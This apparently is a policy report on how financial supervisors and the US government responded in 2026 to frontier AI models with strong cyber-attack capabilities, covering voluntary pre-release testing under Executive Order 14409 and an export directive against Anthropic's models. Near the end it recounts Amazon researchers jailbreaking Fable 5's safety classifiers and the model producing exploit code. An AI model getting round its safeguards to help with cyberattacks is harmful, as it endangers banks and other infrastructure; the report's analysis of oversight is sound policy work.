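
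Singapore relied more on meetings. In *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, Oh (2026) reported that by early May the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) had gathered the chief executives of major financial institutions and told them that boards should take responsibility for the risk instead of leaving it to their IT teams. On 28 July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced a taskforce whose members had been working together since May (MAS and ABS, 2026).

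In the United States, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, responded mostly through speeches. On 1 May she called for supervisors to keep up with developments, coordinate across government and talk regularly with banks of all sizes. On 4 June she told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking. A month later she recommended "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI, according to CNA. These positions are compatible, because a bank's use of AI to summarise documents is separate from its defences against attackers. But she set no public deadline for those defences. New York State's Department of Financial Services gave more practical guidance for a period of heightened threat, covering how to expose fewer systems, detect intruders and recover.

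Germany's supervisor, BaFin, added staff instead of sending another letter. Its president announced a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which examine a narrow subject and take far less time than a full review. Of these instruments, inspections give a supervisor the best evidence of what a bank has done. But a narrow inspection can miss weaknesses outside its subject, and BaFin can inspect only a limited number of firms.

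### Japan brings in the developers

Of these forums, only Japan's included AI developers in its published membership. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the "Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures"* (2026) lists Anthropic's Japanese company, OpenAI and Google alongside large banks, technology suppliers, the finance ministry, the Bank of Japan and Japan's AI safety institute. The group first met on 14 May, with Mizuho Financial Group as chair. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said the group would also have input from the US government, Okasaka reports in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. Katayama met Bessent in Tokyo the day she announced the meeting.

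Eight days after that meeting, the Financial Services Agency asked financial firms to carry out the nine measures in its *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026). It gave roughly one month as a guideline and advised firms to take account of what the developers were doing. The ECB allowed much longer, almost four months, for a plan alone.

The agency said firms should put their most important services first, because they cannot greatly expand their technical staff in a few weeks. They should also close unneeded network connections, remove surplus administrator accounts, and check that maintenance contracts cover patching at night and on holidays. Banks use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first, but the agency warned that attackers increasingly exploit low-scoring flaws as well. It said banks should therefore also consider how a flaw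 could affect their own systems.

The agency keeps the group's discussions secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developers influenced the one-month guideline or gave useful warning of new models. All nine measures in the published request are for financial firms. It includes none for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, such as giving notice before a release or offering Japanese banks early access.

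Forums without developers have to learn about new models from public tests, foreign authorities or the developers' announcements. Hong Kong set up its taskforce partly because news from other countries might reach some institutions before others. Its members include financial authorities, banks, government departments and "cyber experts". Singapore's forum includes MAS, the banks' association, three large banks, the stock exchange and two payment companies, according to Fintech News Singapore. The members of both groups can coordinate a response, but they don't decide when developers release the next model.

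### An invented bank with a 30-day patch cycle

A made-up example shows why supervisors ask for speed and also worry about it. The bank and all the numbers are inventions.

The bank receives 48 important security patches a year. It takes 30 days to install each one, because staff must decide which systems need it, test it and wait for a quiet weekend. Attackers have a working exploit one day after the patch comes out. Each flaw is therefore open to attack for 29 days, and on an average day the bank has about four such flaws.

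If each open flaw carries a 0.01% chance of a serious break-in per day, 48 flaws a year, each open for 29 days, would lead to 0.14 expected break-ins a year, or about one every seven years. With full testing, each patch has a 0.2% chance of causing an outage, so 48 patches a year would cause about one outage every ten years.

If the bank cuts its cycle to three days by testing less, each flaw is open for only two days, but the chance that a patch causes an outage rises to 2%.

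| Approach | Expected break-ins a year | Expected outages a year |
|---|---|---|
| All patches in 30 days | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| All patches in 3 days | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 3 days for internet-facing systems, 30 for the rest | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Hurrying everything nearly removes this source of break-ins but causes about one outage a year. It is worth doing only if a break-in costs the bank more than about seven times as much as an outage.

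The last row assumes that a quarter of the patches are for internet-facing systems and that these systems carry three-quarters of the danger. By hurrying only those patches, the bank gets three-quarters of the security benefit with a quarter of the extra outages. This is worthwhile if a break-in costs at least a little over twice as much as an outage. The ECB and the Japanese agency both told banks to start with exposed systems, and the arithmetic supports that advice as long as a bank knows which of its systems are exposed.

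Better testing helps even more. If automated tests kept the chance of a failed patch at 0.5% in the three-day cycle, rushing every patch would be worthwhile once a break-in did slightly more harm than an outage. Banks cannot build such tests in a month, so the Financial Services Agency treated automation as a medium- to long-term task. In the meantime, it suggested carefully reducing the scope of tests and warned top executives that more outages might follow.

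While it tests the patch, a bank can also protect a system with virtual patching, in which a network device blocks traffic that looks like an attempt to exploit the flaw. The agency cautioned that this covers only traffic that passes through the device, and that attackers may change their code faster than the device's filter can adapt. It also asked banks to decide in advance when they would switch off a service themselves, as a last resort.

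None of these patching schedules helps against a zero-day, because no patch exists. The bank then depends on noticing intruders, keeping them away from important systems and restoring its data.

The example also leaves out other banks. If banks that use the same software all install the same faulty update within three days, their outages happen together and customers cannot pay through another bank. A slower, staggered rollout would let the later banks learn from the first failure. Members of the Financial Stability Board raised a similar concern at its June meeting, noting that patching "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed", according to a newsletter from GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms. But no bank can arrange a staggered rollout by itself, and someone would have to choose which banks stay exposed longest.

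### Is it enough to apply old rules faster?

In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the BIS that works with supervisors, Crisanto and colleagues compared responses in eleven jurisdictions. They found that authorities were generally reinforcing existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience rather than writing new ones for AI. In their view, the foundations of good security remain the same, but frontier AI means banks have to do the same work much faster and more intensively.

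There is a good case for this approach. New legislation takes years, and the authorities needed banks to act within weeks. Existing rules cover patching, access, backups and suppliers, and the ECB's 92% figure suggests that many banks have trouble meeting them. Another rulebook would take up the time of some of the specialists who should be fixing those problems.

The same figure also counts against it, because banks had these weaknesses while the existing rules were in force. A letter that repeats those rules more urgently may not fix the weaknesses either. Supervisors would have to follow it with inspections and, for the slowest banks, penalties. The comparison covers only what authorities asked for, so it can't show how many banks patched faster as a result.

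Some of the delay is also outside the banks' control. A bank cannot install a patch until the software's maker has written it, and many banks hire the same few companies to maintain their systems. The Japanese agency told firms to check that these companies had enough staff to help every client at once. A supplier may promise the same engineers to several banks in separate contracts, and checking for this requires a supervisor who can see all the contracts.

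Crisanto and colleagues see a need for some additions. For banks that use AI agents, which can act on their own, they recommend inventories, activity logs, limits on what the agents can access, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop them. They also say that supervisors need more expertise and that some gaps remain for frontier AI. But all of this concerns banks and their suppliers. Applying existing rules quickly can make a bank harder to attack, but it cannot slow the arrival of stronger models or give the bank access to them.

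### Developers as suppliers

Financial authorities' only route to AI developers is through the rules on banks' outside suppliers, and it starts with contracts. DORA specifies terms that financial firms should have in their agreements with technology suppliers, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. Buch reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for services they outsource.

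APRA found that some firms depended heavily on a single provider for many uses of AI, and that few had tested how they would replace it. Contracts with AI suppliers rarely covered the right to audit, changes to the model or notice of incidents. APRA planned to engage with these suppliers as part of its supervision. APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey later warned of "sovereign access" risk, the risk that a foreign government's decision could cut a bank off from a model it relies on.

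Some laws let authorities deal with the supplier directly. Under DORA, the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector. They can then demand information, inspect the company, recommend changes, and fine it for refusing to cooperate with an inspection. They cannot force it to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. In Britain the Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the financial regulators can then set rules for their services and give them directions. In the US, the Bank Service Company Act requires no designation. It lets federal regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank had performed them itself.

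The EU authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. The 19 companies on it included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Google also develops AI, so the European regime already covered one AI developer through its cloud business.

Designation would give supervisors a regular way to question a developer about outages, security and its plans for a crisis. If Anthropic were designated because many banks used Claude to write software, supervisors could ask whether the service would survive an attack and how quickly Anthropic would warn its bank customers. As with other supplier rules, this power would not cover the general release of Mythos. A developer that sold nothing to banks, or gave away its models' weights, might never come under the regime.

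Supervisors also need to know which AI services banks depend on before they can identify critical suppliers. The EU has an advantage because DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Many other authorities lack such information. In a Cambridge survey, only 24% of supervisors collected data on AI.

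## May and June 2026: the US order on voluntary pre-release testing

Bank supervisors cannot use rules on suppliers to find out what a model can do before its developer releases it. In May 2026 White House officials argued over whether the US government should be able to examine models before release, and on what terms. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit their most capable models for testing but does not require them to.

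### CAISI signs more developers

On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often provide versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can measure the models' full capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, but other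 offices were already drawing up their own plans.

### The ceremony Trump cancelled

One of these was the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. In late April it met with technology and security companies, and separately with their trade groups, to discuss Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used.

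The New York Times reported a broader proposal for an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before they went on sale. Officials had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, which is close to what Trump eventually signed.

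By 20 May the draft had become a voluntary framework. Developers would hand each model to officials 90 days or more ahead of its public launch, and some companies that run critical infrastructure would get early access too, according to a readout that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, instead puts the period at up to 90 days, which would have made 90 days the maximum rather than the minimum and let developers share models closer to release.

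Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with AI executives present, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters. He added that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

The remaining details come from anonymous sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the adviser David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). The timing suggests that the calls mattered, but nobody has published what Musk or Zuckerberg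 told Trump.

### Bessent, Cairncross and the Treasury's place in the order

The cancellation surprised and displeased Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to people who spoke to Mint for *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Bessent had reportedly been impatient for some time. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes tension between him and Cairncross. Its anonymous sources said that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system, and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what. This second-hand evidence of Bessent's opinion does not establish that Cairncross was slow.

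Some in the industry wondered why the Treasury was involved. CISA and NIST usually lead on checking serious vulnerabilities and warning software companies about them, and one industry source told Axios that the Treasury's "substantive expertise" was unclear. The order doesn't explain the Treasury's role. The most likely reason is Bessent's fear, which Mint also reports, that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system. He had been dealing with both the banks and the developers since April, while the administration had significantly cut CISA's funding and staff.

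There is a reasonable case for choosing the Treasury. It knows which financial firms others depend on and can contact their chief executives directly, but it has much less experience of testing AI models. The final order reflects this, as the Treasury helps to design the process but the NSA's director makes the central technical judgement.

### From 90 days to 30

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* bases its account of the following twelve days mostly on unnamed officials and other insiders. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models were growing more powerful and that the government could not put off an order forever. Wiles worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive the text. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a high-level meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and Trump approved the order that night.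 Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order that day.

Sources disagree about whether Wiles or Sacks prevailed. WIRED calls the order a victory for Wiles over Sacks's initial resistance. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the review and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The same article reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause ruling out licences. Wiles may have secured the order while Sacks weakened it. But the framework was already voluntary in the draft of 20 May, so Sacks is unlikely to have won that point in the last few days.

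BGR finds only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The signed order shortens the review from 90 days to 30 and adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day review. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, approves of the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 roughly two months after GPT-5.5.

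The shorter period also leaves defenders more of their head start. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. If the review doesn't slow open-weight developers, a 90-day review would use up 43% to 75% of that lead before any bank received the closed model, and a 30-day review would use up 14% to 25%. The loss would be smaller if those developers learn partly from American models already on sale, because a delay would then slow them too.

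### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process.

Under clause (a), they had to develop a classified benchmark (a set of tests for comparing models' cyber capabilities) and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list includes no one from the Treasury or the Commerce Department.

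Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model that scores just below the threshold, and avoids showing adversaries what the NSA can test. But a developer cannot work out for itself whether its next model will meet the threshold. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to explain.

Under clause (b), a developer can ask whether the framework covers a model still in development. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often described this as 30 days before public release, but a developer that gives the government the full 30 days and then gives its partners a month will release the model publicly two months after giving it to the government.

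Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These conditions protect the developer's trade secrets. They also protect everyone else, because anyone who stole the model from a government computer would have it before banks could use it to prepare their defences.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. This clause sets a procedure for a choice that was disputed ad hoc in April, when Anthropic picked its partners and the White House objected to adding more. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the clause gives no criteria for the choice. The order also tells CISA to make it easier for community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It makes no firmer promise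 of access for small banks. Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury.

Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other required permission to develop or release a model, but officials keep every power that other laws already give them, as section 5 of the order confirms. Section 5 also prevents the order from creating any right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly classed its model as covered would have to base a lawsuit on some other law.

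### One developer, two choices

Suppose a fictional American company, Larkfield, finishes a powerful closed model in August. It wants to release the model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November.

If Larkfield cooperates, it asks in August whether the model is covered. Government testers run the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides that the model is covered. Larkfield hands it over on 1 September. Over the next month, officials study what the model could do to American networks and start fixing the government systems it breaks into. Meanwhile, Larkfield proposes 60 partners. Officials object to five and suggest ten more banks. The order has no rule for settling such disagreements, so the two sides have to negotiate. The partners get the model on 1 October and have a month to find flaws before the public can use it.

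If the testers discover on 25 September that the safeguards fail easily, section 3 gives them no power to extend the review or stop the release. They can tell Larkfield and ask it to wait, and it will probably agree, since it has cooperated so far.

If Larkfield declines, it can release the model to everyone on 1 September without breaking any rule in the order or paying a fine. The NSA can test the model as soon as it is on sale, but even if the director calls the model a covered frontier model, this creates no duty for Larkfield. The company gets two more months of sales, but banks no longer have a month to prepare, because attackers receive the model on the same day as they do.

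The government could still respond under other laws. Federal agencies could stop buying Larkfield's products, or the Commerce Department could restrict exports of the model, as it did with two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order. Larkfield cannot know in advance whether either would happen. A company with federal contracts and many foreign customers might accept a month's delay to reduce that risk. A developer that earns little from either source, or that gives its model's weights away, has much less reason to cooperate.

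### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

The order had its first real test on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, and it had told the government which organisations were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited release "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone at once.

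Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) gives more detail, from a single unnamed source. The source said the request came from Cairncross's office and the White House science office, and concerned a model with "Mythos-like" capability. Altman had also spoken to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Neither of the two offices leads the work under section 3, and no official has said whether the NSA's director had assessed the model against a threshold. Officials improvised the request, though it looked like an early version of the framework.

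The source also said that the government would approve the partners, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. The power to reject partners would have given officials a veto over who was defended first, while a list of names would only have told them whom to call when a partner found something serious. Neither side published the names, so it is hard to tell which happened.

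The preview may have delayed public access to less dangerous models as well as the most dangerous one. OpenAI launched three versions together, Sol, Terra and Luna, and planned to release all of them more widely in the following weeks. It said Terra was about as good as GPT-5.5, which the public could already buy, at half the price.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. The day before, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". Altman had told employees to expect a delay of a couple of weeks and called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model".

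*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had certainly noticed. Axios' source gives a milder account, in which OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that directive. But OpenAI could have briefed officials willingly and still accepted the restriction because of what had happened to Anthropic. Altman's "bad news" comment makes it fairly clear that the company would not have chosen a limited preview by itself. How much the fear of export controls contributed is a matter of inference.

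### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the framework by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported that day that the administration did not intend to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said the government doesn't have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it is unclassified.

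The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Outsiders know about the rulebook's contents only through unnamed people. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The order's own test concerned only cyber capabilities. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This lets officials test roughly what customers will receive, but leaves developers little time to fix any weaknesses found. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's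 own employees have limited access to it. The limit on employee access addresses a gap in many earlier proposals, which ignored what developers do with their models before release.

Officials explicitly stated in the framework that nothing in it restricts open-weight models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A source added that it depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not need. American makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to carry government approval.

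Nolan writes that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but there is no public list of participants. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and audits that six companies signed in September. Few cases of government review are known.

| Model | Government's early access | Public evidence |
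|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Before the limited preview of 26 June; public release on 9 July | OpenAI's launch statement |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Before release | Google's statement of 21 July |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Before release | Altman's interview of early September |

Google's statement comes from Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Astra review is the only one known to have taken place since the framework was completed. OpenAI had rated Astra its first model with a "critical" level of cyber capability, and said in August that it would work with government agencies to test it. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and called the review a "productive process". He noted that it was voluntary, "But we of course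 did it." He did not say whether it took the full 30 days or whether officials had asked for changes. His praise is weak evidence that the review was done well, since OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

The public may also learn less from CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI still published some work that summer, including its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI.

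Foreign financial authorities have a particular reason to want the framework published, because it is unclear whether a foreign government can be one of the trusted partners that receive a model early. Under the 90-day draft, companies had already asked whether a review would stop them from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to test it themselves. A long exclusive period could leave the Bank of England and British banks dependent on the US government for warnings about an American model that British testers were not yet allowed to examine.

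### Arguments over the voluntary design

In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration presented the order as a partnership with industry, in contrast to what it called President Biden's top-down regulation. Anthropic welcomed the order, as did Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes her support for a "voluntary and phased approach" that puts critical infrastructure first.

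Testing was also voluntary for a legal reason. An article in the online journal Just Security argues that Trump could not have imposed a licence by executive order without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to set basic rules after he testified there in 2023, but that it never did. Officials who wanted to see the next models within weeks therefore had to ask for them. Keeping the reviews secret may also make companies more willing to hand over unfinished products, because competitors could not learn about them.

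These are good arguments for starting with a voluntary system, but weaker ones for keeping it voluntary. They are also not reasons why the government cannot publish its procedures without also publishing the benchmark.

Some critics think the order demands too little. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer of the security company Noma, told Infosecurity Magazine in *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that voluntary security programmes work only when they create "real accountability". She pointed out that vulnerability disclosure improved once organisations had places to send reports, timelines and legal protection for people who reported flaws. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, doubted that the government could oversee frontier models alone. He suggested a public-private body backed by regulatory authority and funding from the developers.

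Others object that the order gives the president too much power. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cited both the Anthropic directive and the GPT-5.6 preview. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that outsiders could not detect it without published rules.

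The two complaints are compatible, because a company can be legally free to refuse and still feel unable to. Publishing the rules would answer part of each complaint, and people with very different politics asked for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In a commentary of 10 August, the Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any result.

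Critics of the order differ more over what should replace it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the benchmark as the foundation for a mandatory system, because officials cannot enforce a threshold they cannot measure. Representative Lori Trahan thinks oversight should not be run by the national security agencies, and has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give it to civilian officials. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, require disclosure, and let the developer challenge the decision in court.

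## June 2026: the export control directive against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that said it did not create mandatory licences for new models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, and the control stayed in force for 18 days. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the US government had never before used export law to restrict access to an AI model.

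### Four days in June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Some of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like help with an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

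The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test the safeguards before the release. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told officials the planned date several times and that the officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when officials asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

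Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the administration's response to Mythos since April. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, but added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

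Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

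News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes Lutnick's demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not order a general shutdown, and US citizens could legally have kept using the models in the United States. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

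CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* draws this distinction clearly, but Tom's Hardware wrote that the administration had ordered both models "disabled worldwide". The confusion is understandable because, if Anthropic's source is right, officials did ask for a complete withdrawal by phone that afternoon. The legal order that followed required less, but it still led to a complete withdrawal.

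### How a letter can stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If controls cover a model's weights and Anthropic gives them to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

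Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it keeps them confidential. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign person. Anthropic had no formal hearing before the requirement took effect, though it could then apply for a licence, and Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

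Executive Order 14409 did not prevent the directive, because it disclaimed licensing only under its own testing framework and did not limit officials' other legal powers. In May 2025 the Trump administration had dropped a Biden-era rule that would have put the weights of advanced models under export control. But as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the 2018 Act remained in force. Officials could therefore act within a day, without going to Congress or issuing a new regulation.

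It is disputed whether the Act authorizes a directive this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported skills give some factual support to the second concern, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide ban on these grounds.

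It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau treated remote use of software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

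Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a likely reply from Commerce based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. This transfers some of the other model's skill. The essay questions this reply because engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled code.

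Rozenshtein finds Commerce's position more plausible. He suggests that particular answers, such as those that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, so the legal argument depends partly on how well the filters worked.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the control a week later, which left little for a court to block. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had written to Lutnick to ask whether he had skipped a consultation and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models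 had the same capabilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the control lifted.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the president's adviser, made the fullest public case for the directive in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the directive if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

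Anthropic called the finding narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After checking with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it added that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

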